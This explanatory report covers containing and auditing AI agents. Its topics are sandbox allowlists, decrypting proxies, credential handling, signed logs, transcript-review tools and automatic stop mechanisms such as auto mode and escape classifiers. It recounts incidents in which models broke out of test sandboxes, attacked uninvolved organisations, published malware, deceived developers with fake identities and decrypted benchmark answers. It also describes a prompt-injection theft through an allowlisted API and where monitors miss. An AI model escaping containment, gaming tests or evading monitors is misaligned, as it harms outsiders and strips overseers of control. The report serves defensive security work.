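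The University of Cambridge engineers start every sandbox on a profile that permits common development services and blocks everything else. If a project needs another site, its engineers add the name to a small file stored beside the code, and a colleague reviews the addition as they would a code change. Without that rule, exceptions accumulate on one engineer's machine, where nobody else can tell what the sandbox can reach. When the proxy blocks a request, the engineer can look up the reason in a log and decide whether the project needs the site. The engineers describe this setup as an experiment and have not published figures on how well it works.

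Even a short list of permitted services can give a sandbox a path to the internet, because those services have connections of their own. Before the July incident, OpenAI disabled internet access for some tasks but let the sandboxes reach a package service that it hosted internally. That service could use the internet to fetch packages, and the agents found ways to make it send other requests. The sandboxes' isolation therefore depended on the security of the package service. OpenAI has since built network controls intended to prevent the compromise of a single sandbox or supporting service from opening a path to the internet.

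### Inspecting encrypted traffic

Programs encrypt most of what they send over the web. A basic proxy passes the encrypted data along without reading it, so it can restrict which sites an agent contacts but not what the agent does there. Even that restriction is unreliable, because the proxy gets the site's name from the program inside the sandbox, which could give a false one. Anthropic warns that code in its process sandbox could exploit this to reach hosts that are not on the allowed list.

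Developers who need a stronger guarantee can use a proxy that decrypts the traffic. Web encryption normally prevents this because, before a program sends anything private, it checks the site's certificate, a digital proof of identity signed by an authority the program trusts. The proxy cannot produce the real site's certificate, so the program would end the connection. The developer therefore adds the proxy's own signing authority to the ones that programs in the sandbox trust. Programs then make encrypted connections to the proxy, which decrypts each request, checks or alters it, encrypts it again and sends it to the real site.

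A proxy that decrypts traffic lets a developer permit downloads from a site while refusing uploads to it. The developer then has to manage certificates, and the proxy becomes a valuable target because it handles every message in readable form. Anthropic's process sandbox does not inspect encrypted traffic by default, and the company presents inspection as an option for developers whose threat model requires it.

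In Claude Code and Cowork, tool calls go through proxies that can also inspect a tool's results before the model reads them, and a small, fast model can do this inspection. It slows the agent down and misses some attacks. Anthropic still prefers it to checking afterwards, because once hidden instructions have caused an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

### Keeping secrets out of the sandbox

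The simplest way to protect a password is to leave it out of the sandbox. This takes care, because software projects accumulate secrets in places programmers forget about. Anthropic recommends removing certain files before sharing a folder with an agent, including settings files with database passwords, saved logins for the main cloud providers, tokens for publishing packages, and private keys. Sharing the folder as read-only does not protect these secrets, since reading a key is enough to steal it. Anthropic suggests copying only the source files the task requires.

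A sandbox can contain sensitive information besides passwords. UK AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in one of its sandboxes and asked it to find out everything it could about its own deployment, including the purpose. At first the agent had no outside network access except through internal proxies to language models. It still identified the institute by name, inferred the operator's full name, worked out part of the cloud infrastructure and reconstructed a timeline of the institute's research. The researchers had asked it to look for this information, so an agent doing ordinary work might never do so. But blocking network access evidently doesn't hide details that are already inside the sandbox, and an agent that later got out could use what it had learned about the infrastructure.

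When a task requires a login, giving the agent one with limited permissions and a short lifetime can reduce the danger. *Securing AI testing environments* recommends credentials of this kind that operators can revoke quickly. In Cowork, for example, the user's real credentials stay in the host's password store, and the virtual machine gets a token with reduced permissions that lasts one session. Anthropic can revoke the token without cancelling the user's own login. The expiry time mostly helps against someone who steals the token to use later. Reduced permissions matter more against an agent that misuses the token during the session, because it can act before the token expires.

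A stricter method is never to give the agent the secret. Suppose the agent has to download code from a private repository. It sends the request without a password. A proxy outside the sandbox checks that the request is permitted, adds the password, forwards the request and returns the reply. Nothing the agent can read contains the password, so the agent cannot be tricked into revealing it. The developer also has to protect only one copy of the secret, however many agents are running.

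The proxy can't add anything to an encrypted request without the decryption described above. Anthropic offers custom tools as an alternative. The agent calls a tool to fetch the code, the tool passes the command to a program on the host, and that program logs in to the repository over its own encrypted connection. This avoids the trouble with certificates, but someone has to write and maintain a tool for each service. A decrypting proxy is harder to set up but works with any web service.

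Both methods stop the agent from copying the credential but do much less to stop the agent from using it. If the credential permits deleting the repository and the proxy forwards deletion requests, the agent can delete the repository without seeing the credential. The credential's permissions therefore still matter. Anthropic notes that an agent that can only read a database is safe to deploy far more widely than one that can write to it.

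### Data theft through an approved domain

Cowork had most of these protections when an outside party reported a way to steal files from it. Its allowlist included the address of Anthropic's API, the service through which software uses Claude, because Cowork cannot function without it. Hidden instructions in a file in the user's folder could lead Claude to upload the user's other files through that API to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the files through because their destination was on the allowlist.

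Every component worked correctly, including the virtual machine that contained Claude and the proxy that enforced the list of allowed domains. Keeping the user's credentials on the host did not help, because the files went to somebody else's account. The list could not be tightened to exclude the domain involved, because Cowork needed that domain more than any other.

Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", meaning that it gives the agent every function available at that address. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. Allowing the agent to contact Anthropic's API so that Claude could answer questions also allowed it to upload files to any Anthropic account. Similarly, an agent that can download a public project from a code-hosting site may also be able to publish one. Even for a one-line change, a reviewer should therefore consider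 what a stranger could do with everything the site offers, which matters much more than whether the site is reputable.

Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding another proxy inside the virtual machine to intercept traffic to Anthropic's API. This proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so an upload to a different account fails. It also blocks request options that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic put the check in the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

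The fix seems sound for this case, but it has two limitations. The check runs inside the boundary, so an agent that took complete control of the virtual machine could presumably defeat it. Anthropic was also unusually well placed to write the check, because it runs the service and knows every function. A developer who allows access to another company's site has to work out how each function could be misused, and repeat that work as the company changes them. Anthropic makes a similar point about remote tools, whose behaviour can change at any time after a user approves them.

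### Should cyber tests use the live internet?

People generally agree that most agents are safer with less network access, and the disagreement is about convenience. But in tests of hacking ability, restrictions can make the results inaccurate.

Until the summer of 2026, UK AISI deliberately gave models open internet access in tests of dangerous capabilities and switched off some of their safety filters. It did this to find the most that a model could do, and called it common practice in evaluations of the most advanced models. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explained that the access mirrored the tools a real attacker would have, and announced tighter controls. UK AISI made the change after running one challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, according to its *Incident Report* (2026), an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet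 against real people and organisations.

Dan Lahav, chief executive of the testing company Irregular, argued in Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) that measuring a model's capabilities requires getting "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". He and others suggested giving certain models controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. Models in some of Irregular's own tests reached the public internet through a misconfiguration after being told, according to OpenAI, that they had no access. This is a reason to doubt how well testers can control access, but it doesn't refute Lahav's argument about measurement.

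Testing a model in a sealed environment can understate its abilities. Real attackers look up newly published flaws, search for leaked passwords and use one compromised service to attack another. OpenAI's models did the last two in July. A sealed test has no leaked passwords unless the designer plants some, and no unrelated companies' servers to use in an attack, so a model that is good at these things gets no credit for them. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, so a score that is too low could lead them to release a model with too few safeguards to people who do have internet access.

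Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, was more fatalistic. He said that models are already being tested on the internet, "intentionally or not", and that the damage is done. He may well be right, but that is not a reason to test more models there.

People who want complete separation point first to the risk to the public. The owners of the systems that a model attacks never agreed to take part and may not know about the attack. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, thinks there may be victims that nobody has identified. Andrew Scott of the security company Todyl told Alspach that developers of models with advanced hacking skills have a responsibility to protect the broader public, and he wanted the industry to discuss whether to slow down. Technology companies have also kept their sandboxes off the internet for decades when studying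 malicious software, so testing with live internet access departs from normal practice.

Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture, argued that a true air gap "kind of isn't optional anymore" because agents will look for weaknesses in whatever contains them and try to hop to the next layer. This is the main difficulty for Lahav's proposal, since controlled access depends on a filter that has to hold against the model whose hacking ability is being tested. A realistic test reveals more when the model is more capable, but the filter is then harder to trust. Cowork showed a further problem, which is that even a filter that works perfectly lets the agent use everything a permitted site offers.

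For now, the largest developers have chosen to separate their models from the internet during evaluations or training. Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations on 9 October 2026. Two weeks later, as Constantin reported, OpenAI announced the same for all training of its most advanced models until better safeguards exist, citing the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. Neither company has gone as far as the air gap that Sidhu wants.

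### Substitutes for the live internet

How much a sealed test misses depends on what the evaluator substitutes for the internet. A stored copy of the web, like the one OpenAI now uses in training, is a fair substitute when a model only needs to find information. But the model can't use it to log in to a real account or learn of a flaw published after the copy was made.

Local copies of software packages remove the most common reason for a coding agent to go online, but the collection must be fixed. Although OpenAI's package service appeared local, it provided a connection to the internet because it fetched any package it did not already have.

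To test attacks, evaluators build simulated networks called cyber ranges. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a small, weakly defended company network, and in April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. A harder range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The range's designers planted no route in, so the models had to find unplanned weaknesses, which answers a common complaint about artificial tests. A range can therefore distinguish between very capable models without putting outsiders at risk. But a range that a model solves every time gives only a lower limit on the model's ability, so UK AISI now needs a harder one.

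UK AISI tested how models treat outsiders within their reach by having other language models simulate the entire scenario, including the responses to every action, so no command ran on a real system. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks outside its assigned task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. For example, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. This method can measure what a model attempts before release, at no risk to anyone. It provides much weaker evidence of whether the attacks would succeed, because the language model simulating the responses may be wrong about how real software or people would respond.

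A model might also behave differently if it realises that the scenario is artificial. Anthropic has seen a Claude model work out, without prompting, which benchmark it was taking, and then use that knowledge to decrypt the answers. Live network access would make a test harder to recognise, which is perhaps the best remaining argument for it, but a model can still recognise a well-known challenge on a real network.

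## What can be recorded and audited?

An allowlist or a password proxy can fail without anyone noticing at the time, and whoever investigates afterwards can use only the records that someone chose beforehand to keep. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 UK AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, treats investigating incidents as a separate task from auditing a model before release and monitoring it in use. An investigator has more time than a monitor that has to decide quickly whether to block an action.

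### Five kinds of record

| Record | Question it can answer after an incident | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | What did people ask the agent to do, what did it read, and how did it explain its steps? | Reasons the model never wrote down |
| Tool calls | Which commands did the agent request, and what came back? | Other programs that those commands started |
| System events in the sandbox | Which programs ran, and which files did they open or change? | The purpose of any of it |
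| Network traffic | Which outside services did the sandbox contact, when, and how much data moved? | The contents of encrypted connections |
| Calls to the model provider | Which model answered, what text did it receive, and whose account paid? | What the agent did with the answers |

Transcripts and tool-call logs overlap. According to UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a transcript typically includes the task instruction, the agent's commentary and its tool calls. A separate log of tool calls is still useful because the harness can record exactly what it executed and when.

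Suppose a company discovers that a stranger has been using one of its cloud keys, and an agent recently worked on a project containing that key. The transcript may show that the agent read a web page with hidden instructions and then opened the key file. But if the agent ran a script from the project and the script opened the file, the transcript may contain only the script's name. The investigator then needs system events to find out which files the script touched. Network records can show whether the sandbox sent anything out around that time, but they can't confirm that the data included the key unless a proxy decrypted the traffic.

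The log of model calls matters because any text an agent reads normally goes to the model as part of the conversation. If the agent reads a key, the model's provider may therefore hold a copy, even if no one stole the key from the sandbox.

### Inside or outside the sandbox

Software inside the sandbox can record the most detail, because it runs beside the agent's programs and can log each one as it starts. It is also the easiest to tamper with. In *Tracekit Box*, Ghosh (2026) argues that an agent with administrator rights can shut down such software, deprive it of resources or feed it false information. An investigator would then have to rely on the agent's own account of what happened.

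A harness outside the sandbox keeps its log out of the agent's reach, but it can record only the commands it passes in and the text that comes back. A proxy can record only connections. The data available to a hypervisor is even harder to interpret. When an agent in a virtual machine saves notes.txt, the host's software receives blocks of data for a virtual disk, which someone would have to reconstruct into files.

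Stronger isolation tends to reduce visibility, partly because it keeps the agent's requests away from the host's kernel. A container's requests go to that kernel, so a program on the host can log the name of every file the container writes and the process that wrote it. A virtual machine handles those requests in its own kernel, so the host loses its best view of what the agent is doing.

Developers can recover some of the lost detail by recording inside the sandbox and sending each entry out immediately. An agent that later takes control can stop the recorder or falsify new entries, but it can't change the copies already sent. Airlock sends its logs to an outside service for a similar reason, but it creates them in a separate virtual machine. Ghosh plans to add a recorder inside his sandbox and compare its entries with those made on the host, so that a mismatch would reveal a gap.

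Ordinary security logs outside the test can help too. In July 2026 UK AISI described a hacking test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model tried to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert there but caused no damage. The alert didn't depend on anybody reading the transcript, which is a good reason to keep security monitoring running around a sandbox.

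### Cowork and the customers' security software

The corporate customers who could not see inside Cowork's virtual machine were relying on endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which many companies install on employees' computers. It monitors which programs start and what they do, and alerts a security team if the pattern resembles an attack. Cowork's virtual machine showed up in this software as a single hypervisor process, so an agent could open hundreds of files inside the virtual machine without the security team seeing it.

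Some of these companies must show regulators or auditors that they can see what happens on every computer, so they couldn't accept the blind spot in return for stronger isolation. As of May 2026, Anthropic's remedy was to let administrators retrieve event logs from Cowork after the fact. Anthropic acknowledges that this is not live monitoring and advises other developers to plan for the problem early.

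Investigators can answer many of their questions from exported logs. But if an agent sends out a confidential file at noon and an administrator collects the log that evening, the log can only help limit the consequences. UK AISI evidently considers this timing important, because after an incident in its own testing it added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its evaluations. The customer also depends on Anthropic's choice of which events to log, whereas the customer's own EDR software would have recorded events independently.

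Moving Cowork's local connectors out of the virtual machine probably made them less isolated but restored some visibility, because EDR software should be able to monitor them when they run directly on the user's computer.

This problem is easier for a developer testing its own models, because it controls what goes into the virtual machine and can install recording software there. But it can't rely on that software if the agent might take control of the guest kernel. Cowork's customers could not see into the virtual machine from outside, and they could not install recording software inside it because it belonged to another company's product.

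### Tracekit Box: a signature at every exit

Tracekit Box, an open-source system that Ghosh released in October 2026, focuses on what enters and leaves the sandbox. Each job runs in its own microVM with no network card. The exits, which Ghosh calls doors, are a few channels to a program on the host. They carry commands, network connections, uses of passwords, calls to models and the agent's finished changes to files. A separate program called the signer decides whether to allow each command, connection and file change, and signs a record of the decision with a secret key the agent cannot reach.

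A package download from an approved site goes through a proxy on the host, as in the earlier example, but with extra checks. The proxy first looks up the site's address and blocks the connection if the address belongs to an internal system. Otherwise, it sends the request to the signer, which applies its own rules and signs its decision before any connection opens. If the signer allows the request, the proxy connects, and the signer later signs a record of the outcome.

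A connection to a site that is not on the allowlist needs approval from a person as well as the signer. The connection waits up to two minutes for the person's answer, and the record includes that answer too.

Every record contains a fingerprint that links it to the previous one, so a later change or deletion would break the chain. At the end of the job, the operator can export the records as a bundle that other people can check on their own. Ghosh's demonstration produced 102 signed records, including decisions on 7 commands and 39 connections. One connection tried to reach an unapproved site, and the records include its refusal after nobody approved it. They also include the use of one password, with its name and destination but not its value.

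Ghosh considers silently losing a record worse than never promising to keep it, because a reader couldn't tell whether an event never happened or just wasn't recorded. Tracekit Box therefore won't start without a signer. If it can't store certain essential records, such as the use of a password, it stops the microVM and notes the gap. However, it individually records at most 20 of its own refusals per second and keeps a count of the rest.

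### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that whoever held the key signed that record and that nobody has altered it since. The chain shows where the record belongs in the run. Neither shows that the record was true when signed.

During testing, Ghosh found that the proxy failed to check one unusual form of request properly. It could have sent a real password towards the wrong site while the record named only the approved one, and the signature on that record would still have been valid. Ghosh fixed this fault and eight others that he found by feeding the software large amounts of malformed input.

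A signature's value also depends on who could have used the key. In all of Ghosh's published runs, the signer ran under the same user account as the software that manages the microVMs. The agent couldn't forge a record, but any other program running under that account could. If the signer had its own account, only the machine's administrators and whoever controlled that account could forge one. A witness on another computer could also countersign the records at intervals, which would expose any later rewriting. Without such measures, the bundle is of limited use to an outsider who distrusts the operator, because the operator could have fabricated all of it.

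Signatures also cannot show that a record is complete. For that, Ghosh relies on the microVM having no exits other than the doors. The bundle includes a statement that the job ran in such a microVM but cannot prove it. The completeness of the record therefore depends on the isolation, because an agent that escaped from the microVM could act without passing through any of the doors.

Recording only at entry and exit points leaves two more gaps. If the host starts a script that runs a hundred other programs, the record contains one decision about the script, plus whatever those programs did at an exit. For most encrypted connections, the proxy records which site the agent contacted but not what it sent. If Cowork had been running in Tracekit Box during the theft through Anthropic's API, and the proxy had been set up to read traffic to that service, the record would probably have included the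 upload's path and size. Those details would have been useful, but the record would not have identified the account that received the files.

All 13 of Ghosh's tests of the complete system passed, but they were scripted checks of individual access points. Nobody has yet reported putting a capable agent inside and telling it to escape. Ghosh also hasn't measured how much the signing slows an agent down. So far, the system is better evidence that such records are practical to make than that they would survive a determined attack.

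### Keeping records across an organisation

A research organisation may run thousands of tests on models from several companies, and its records are hard to use if each researcher stores them differently. In June 2026, UK AISI released its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the systems behind its evaluations. The guide's five parts cover running tests, isolating them, connecting to model providers, giving researchers a place to work, and hosting very large models.

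Two of these parts matter most for audits. The first is built around Inspect, which keeps detailed logs and traces of each test. The harness makes these logs outside the sandbox, so they have the protection and the blind spots described above. The second, Connect, sits between researchers and the model providers. The organisation can use it to audit its researchers' calls and control their spending. If researchers used their own accounts instead, an investigator would have to identify the accounts and then collect the records from each provider.

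Shared software also makes it easier for one evaluator to check another's work. METR has built its testing platform on Inspect, and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests models, replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial. A tool that reads Inspect's logs can therefore be useful to several organisations. But if Inspect doesn't log some kind of event, they may all lack evidence of it.

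### Reading the transcripts

Keeping records is often easier than reading them. In October 2025, UK AISI's evaluations were producing thousands of transcripts, each as long as dozens of printed pages. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, used language models to search its own transcripts for cheating because reading them all by hand was infeasible, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*.

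Such reviewers miss some cases. UK AISI built a similar monitor to detect cheating, revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it on examples that people had identified, but still treated its counts as lower bounds.

In October 2026, UK AISI released Transect, an open-source tool for reading the longest transcripts, with an accompanying paper of the same name (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026). Simple programs extract facts already in the transcript, such as when a person sent the agent a message. Language models then judge what the agent was doing at each point, choosing from a list of activities the evaluators defined in advance. Transect puts the facts and judgements on one timeline and links every label to the passage it came from, so reviewers can check it.

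Pilditch and colleagues demonstrated Transect on a run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a machine-learning research paper. The agent started 79 sub-agents (agents to which it delegated parts of the work), and together they generated almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Reading that much English prose would take one person about four months full-time. Transect showed that the lead agent spent a long opening stretch on permissions and set-up, and that most of the tokens went into writing and reviewing the paper. Only 2 of the lead agent's 580 outputs were labelled as forming hypotheses.

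That last number is less certain than it looks because each output could have only one main label, so the judge may have overlooked hypotheses that the agent formed while doing something else. Pilditch and colleagues call a missing label weak evidence that the behaviour was absent. An investigator should be equally cautious about a report with no misconduct labels.

The judge classified every output five times and gave the same label each time for about 82% of them. This measures consistency, but a model can make the same mistake five times. Measuring accuracy would require comparing the labels with those of human experts, which the demonstration didn't do. The judge was also Claude Opus 4.7, the same model as the agent. That hardly matters for sorting research activities, but someone looking for deliberate misbehaviour would probably want one or more different judges.

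Other limitations came from the transcript. Pilditch and colleagues traced 922 occasions on which one part of the system opened a file that another had written, but they could not classify the purpose of 558 of them, or about 61%. The analysis left out some commands and direct messages between agents, and the records often lacked the file's contents at the time or the results that a sub-agent sent back. Transect's labels for sub-agents describe what the lead agent asked them to do, which may differ from what they did. Its timeline gives the order of events but not the time between them, so an investigator would need other logs to match an agent's action to a connection made at a particular time.

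### When the transcript explains less

Even a perfect tool for reading a model's words and actions is useful only if they are informative. In pre-release tests of new models, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. This weakening affects investigations as well as live monitoring, since UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) counts understanding what happened after an incident as part of oversight.

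Transcripts are still useful despite this finding. If the harness logged a command that deleted a folder, the log is just as reliable when the model gave no reason for the command. An investigator can therefore still establish what an agent did, provided the developer kept good records outside the agent's reach. Motives are harder to establish, because the investigator relies heavily on what the model wrote before it acted to decide whether it misunderstood its instructions, followed a planted instruction or knowingly broke a rule. Pilditch and colleagues met a harmless version of this problem when they could not tell whether their agent had done little scientific thinking or had done it without writing it down.

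## How can a run be stopped automatically?

Even a complete log helps people only after an agent has acted. Preventing harm requires intervening during the run, often within seconds, when the people responsible may be asleep or overseeing hundreds of other runs. Developers can use four kinds of stop. Software can carry out all four, although a person usually decides whether to cut off a whole environment.

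| Stop | What triggers it | Who or what can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Time, tokens, memory or some other count reaches a number set in advance | The evaluator, by raising the limit and running the task again |
| Refusal of one action | A rule or a monitor classes a tool call as too dangerous | The user, by approving the action or performing it personally |
| End of the run | A monitor detects a serious violation, or refusals pile up | A person, by starting a new run |
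| Cut-off of an environment | Someone discovers an incident or a fault | Whoever controls the credentials and the network, by issuing new keys or reopening connections |

A fixed limit requires no judgement about what the agent is doing, so the agent can't get past it by persuasion. But it allows an attack to run for as long as useful work could. Anthropic's assessment of its 2026 security incidents describes a hacking test in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. The model tried to abort the task, but the command failed because the harness was misconfigured. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and it also broke into an uninvolved organisation's computer. The session ended only when the model used up its token budget. The runs behind Anthropic's incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each, so tighter budgets would have limited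 the harm, but they would also have cut off legitimate long tasks.

### Refusing a single action

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a monitor. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives the example of a user who asks Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of a project. Claude prepares to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Auto mode handles the request like this:

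1. Claude Code checks whether the tool call needs review. Reading files doesn't, and neither does editing files in the project folder, where the user can inspect the changes later. Deleting branches from a server does.
2. The monitor, which is another language model, gives a quick yes-or-no verdict. Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
3. If the quick verdict is to block, the monitor considers the call again, this time reasoning about what the user authorised.
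4. If it still decides to block, the harness refuses the call, gives Claude the reason and tells it to look for a safer approach.
5. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands the decision to the user. If it is running with no user present, it ends the process.

The monitor reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes Claude's own commentary so that Claude can't persuade the monitor to approve something. It also removes the results of tool calls, because planted instructions usually arrive in them. Without those results, the monitor sometimes can't tell whether Claude looked up the name of a job it is trying to cancel or made the name up.

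A later experiment suggests that removing the commentary is wise. Anthropic ran a different monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, on the run in which Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on the internet. The model had repeatedly written that its environment was a simulation. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read this reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't.

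Delegation creates another problem because a sub-agent gets its instructions from the main agent, and to a monitor these look like a user's orders. Auto mode therefore checks a task before Claude delegates it and reviews the sub-agent's actions when it finishes, though the second check can only attach a warning to the results.

Users can overrule most of the monitor's refusals, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets to an outside address. The monitor should never approve these actions, even if the user asks, so a user who insists has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

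### What an 83% catch rate means over ten actions

Anthropic calls an action overeager if the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. It collected 52 real examples from its employees' sessions. Auto mode missed 17% of them (about nine) and caught the rest before they ran.

An agent that works for hours may overreach more than once. With a catch rate of 83%, the chance of catching all of ten such actions would be 0.83¹⁰, or about 16%, if they were independent. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 70% to 91%, which puts the chance of catching all ten between 3% and nearly 40%.

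Auto mode's misses probably aren't independent, because they tend to share a cause. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, one user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) did not give Claude permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A monitor that misreads a request once will probably misread it again when the agent tries something similar.

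This would concentrate the misses in fewer runs. In the extreme case, the monitor catches either all ten actions or none. The chance of catching all ten then rises from 16% to 83%, but the chance of missing all ten rises from almost zero to 17%. Clustering therefore reduces the risk if one miss is enough to cause a disaster, but increases it if serious harm takes several successful steps.

Some evidence suggests that a monitor's misses cluster in particular runs. When Anthropic tested auto mode on transcripts from three of its incidents, the monitor would have refused 66% of the actions in one, 55% in another and 7% in the third. The differences are large, although the transcripts include harmless actions, so the percentages don't show what share of harmful actions the monitor would have caught. Anthropic suspects that the third run looked like a normal hacking exercise, which the monitor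 had instructions to allow.

If an agent responds to refusals by changing its approach until something works, the chance of catching every attempt may fall below 16%. In a small number of replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a refusal by trying something similar, which auto mode usually refused again. The limit of three refusals in a row helps because it stops a persistent agent before it can make many more attempts.

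### Is the monitor better than a person?

The 83% figure comes from an early version of the monitor. Anthropic has kept adjusting it since, partly with the tests that O’Rahilly and Kaviani describe in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (2026). Apollo Research also attacked auto mode with synthetic examples. Auto mode's miss rate on these examples fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Apollo checked some of those improvements on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

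In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode with human reviewers. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers also became less careful, rejecting about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a typical user. The true gap may therefore be smaller, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the difference.

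Data from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

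### Ending the run

Before July 2026, Anthropic relied largely on the configuration of its test environments to contain models during hacking evaluations. It watched some high-risk tests live, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the tests finished. When it discovered that models had reached real systems, it paused the evaluations and built its real-time classifier to detect escape attempts and unexpected internet access.

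This classifier blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person, whereas auto mode lets the agent try another approach. Ending the task makes sense in a hacking test, where the work rewards persistence and another approach could be another attempt to escape.

Anthropic reports that the new monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents, but it gives no catch rate and has published no false-alarm rate for the classifier. The incidents are also a fairly easy test, because Anthropic designed the classifier in response to them.

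Training needs a different version of the classifier. A model in training is rewarded for successful behaviour, so if being flagged reduces that reward, the model may learn to avoid detection rather than to stay in the sandbox. Anthropic says it modified the classifier to avoid creating this incentive, but hasn't explained how. At the end of August, most training had resumed, while some high-risk environments remained paused until people could review them or an updated classifier was ready.

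Anthropic also asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to end a run if a monitor detects a violation. They must give the monitor a description of the permitted targets and actions, since it can't otherwise distinguish an assigned attack from an unauthorised one.

Another kind of trigger is a honeytoken, a decoy such as a fake password that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) combines honeytokens with checks on the model's inference to detect and stop agents that exceed their task or escape. A honeytoken alarm should be easier to interpret than a judgement about whether a command looks dangerous, but an agent that never touches the decoy won't set it off.

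### Cutting off a whole environment

Ending one run is not enough if the fault affects every run. When Anthropic found transcripts on 23 July 2026 suggesting that Claude had reached the internet, it stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It later paused riskier training environments for several weeks. Stopping this much at once also interrupts safe work, which is one reason to leave the decision to people.

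Revoking credentials can stop harm that ending a run cannot. If an agent has already sent a password to another computer, someone may keep using it after the sandbox is gone unless the password is revoked. Revocation is easier if each environment has its own credentials, like Cowork's session tokens. Organisations should also rehearse emergency shutdowns, as *Securing AI testing environments* recommends.

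### The cost of a sensitive trigger

Auto mode provides a rare published measurement of the trade-off between misses and false alarms. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real tool calls by employees as well as the 52 overeager actions:

| Version | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick verdict only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick verdict, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

If auto mode used only the quick verdict, its chance of catching all of ten independent overeager actions would rise from 16% to about 50%, but it would also block about 21 times as many harmless calls. Anthropic accepted the lower chance of catching them all in exchange for fewer interruptions.

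A false-alarm rate of 0.4% per tool call would be too high for a trigger that ends the run. If false alarms were independent, about 33% of harmless runs with 100 tool calls would have at least one, as would 98% of runs with 1,000 calls. This rate is acceptable in auto mode because a false alarm usually causes only one retry. A classifier that ends long runs needs a far lower rate, so the lack of a published figure for Anthropic's evaluation classifier is a significant gap.

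Some triggers would make legitimate hacking tests impossible. When Anthropic ran the cyber classifiers from its public models on the incident transcripts, they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, before the model had done anything harmful, because the instructions described an attack exercise. Those classifiers would have prevented the incidents, but Anthropic doesn't use them or auto mode in cyber evaluations because they flag too much.

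A less sensitive trigger can still distort the results. Suppose a model would solve 50 of 100 challenges if left alone, but the trigger ends 20 runs, including 15 that would have succeeded. This can happen because persistent models are more likely both to solve challenges and to probe their surroundings. The remaining 35 successes give a score of 35% if the stopped runs count as failures and 44% if they are left out, so both methods underestimate the model. Evaluators should therefore report how many runs a monitor ended.

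Frequent alarms also make people less attentive, as Babcock and colleagues feared. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer. Auto mode has a similar weakness when it hands a decision back to the user, since users approve 97% of ordinary permission prompts. They may take more care with requests that follow three refusals in a row, because those are rarer. Users don't approve everything automatically, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

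### What a stop cannot undo

The malicious software that Mythos 5 published was public for less than an hour before the software registry's own security systems removed it. By then, 15 real systems had run it, and the model had used credentials taken from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. Ending the run then would have stopped the model from doing more, but it wouldn't have removed the software from those systems or made the stolen credentials secret again.

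Smaller actions can also be irreversible. Claude submitted real forms to websites during internal tests and use, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Cutting live web access for evaluations prevented more submissions from those tests, but the recipients already had the earlier ones. For actions that reach outsiders, a monitor therefore has to block the tool call before it runs.

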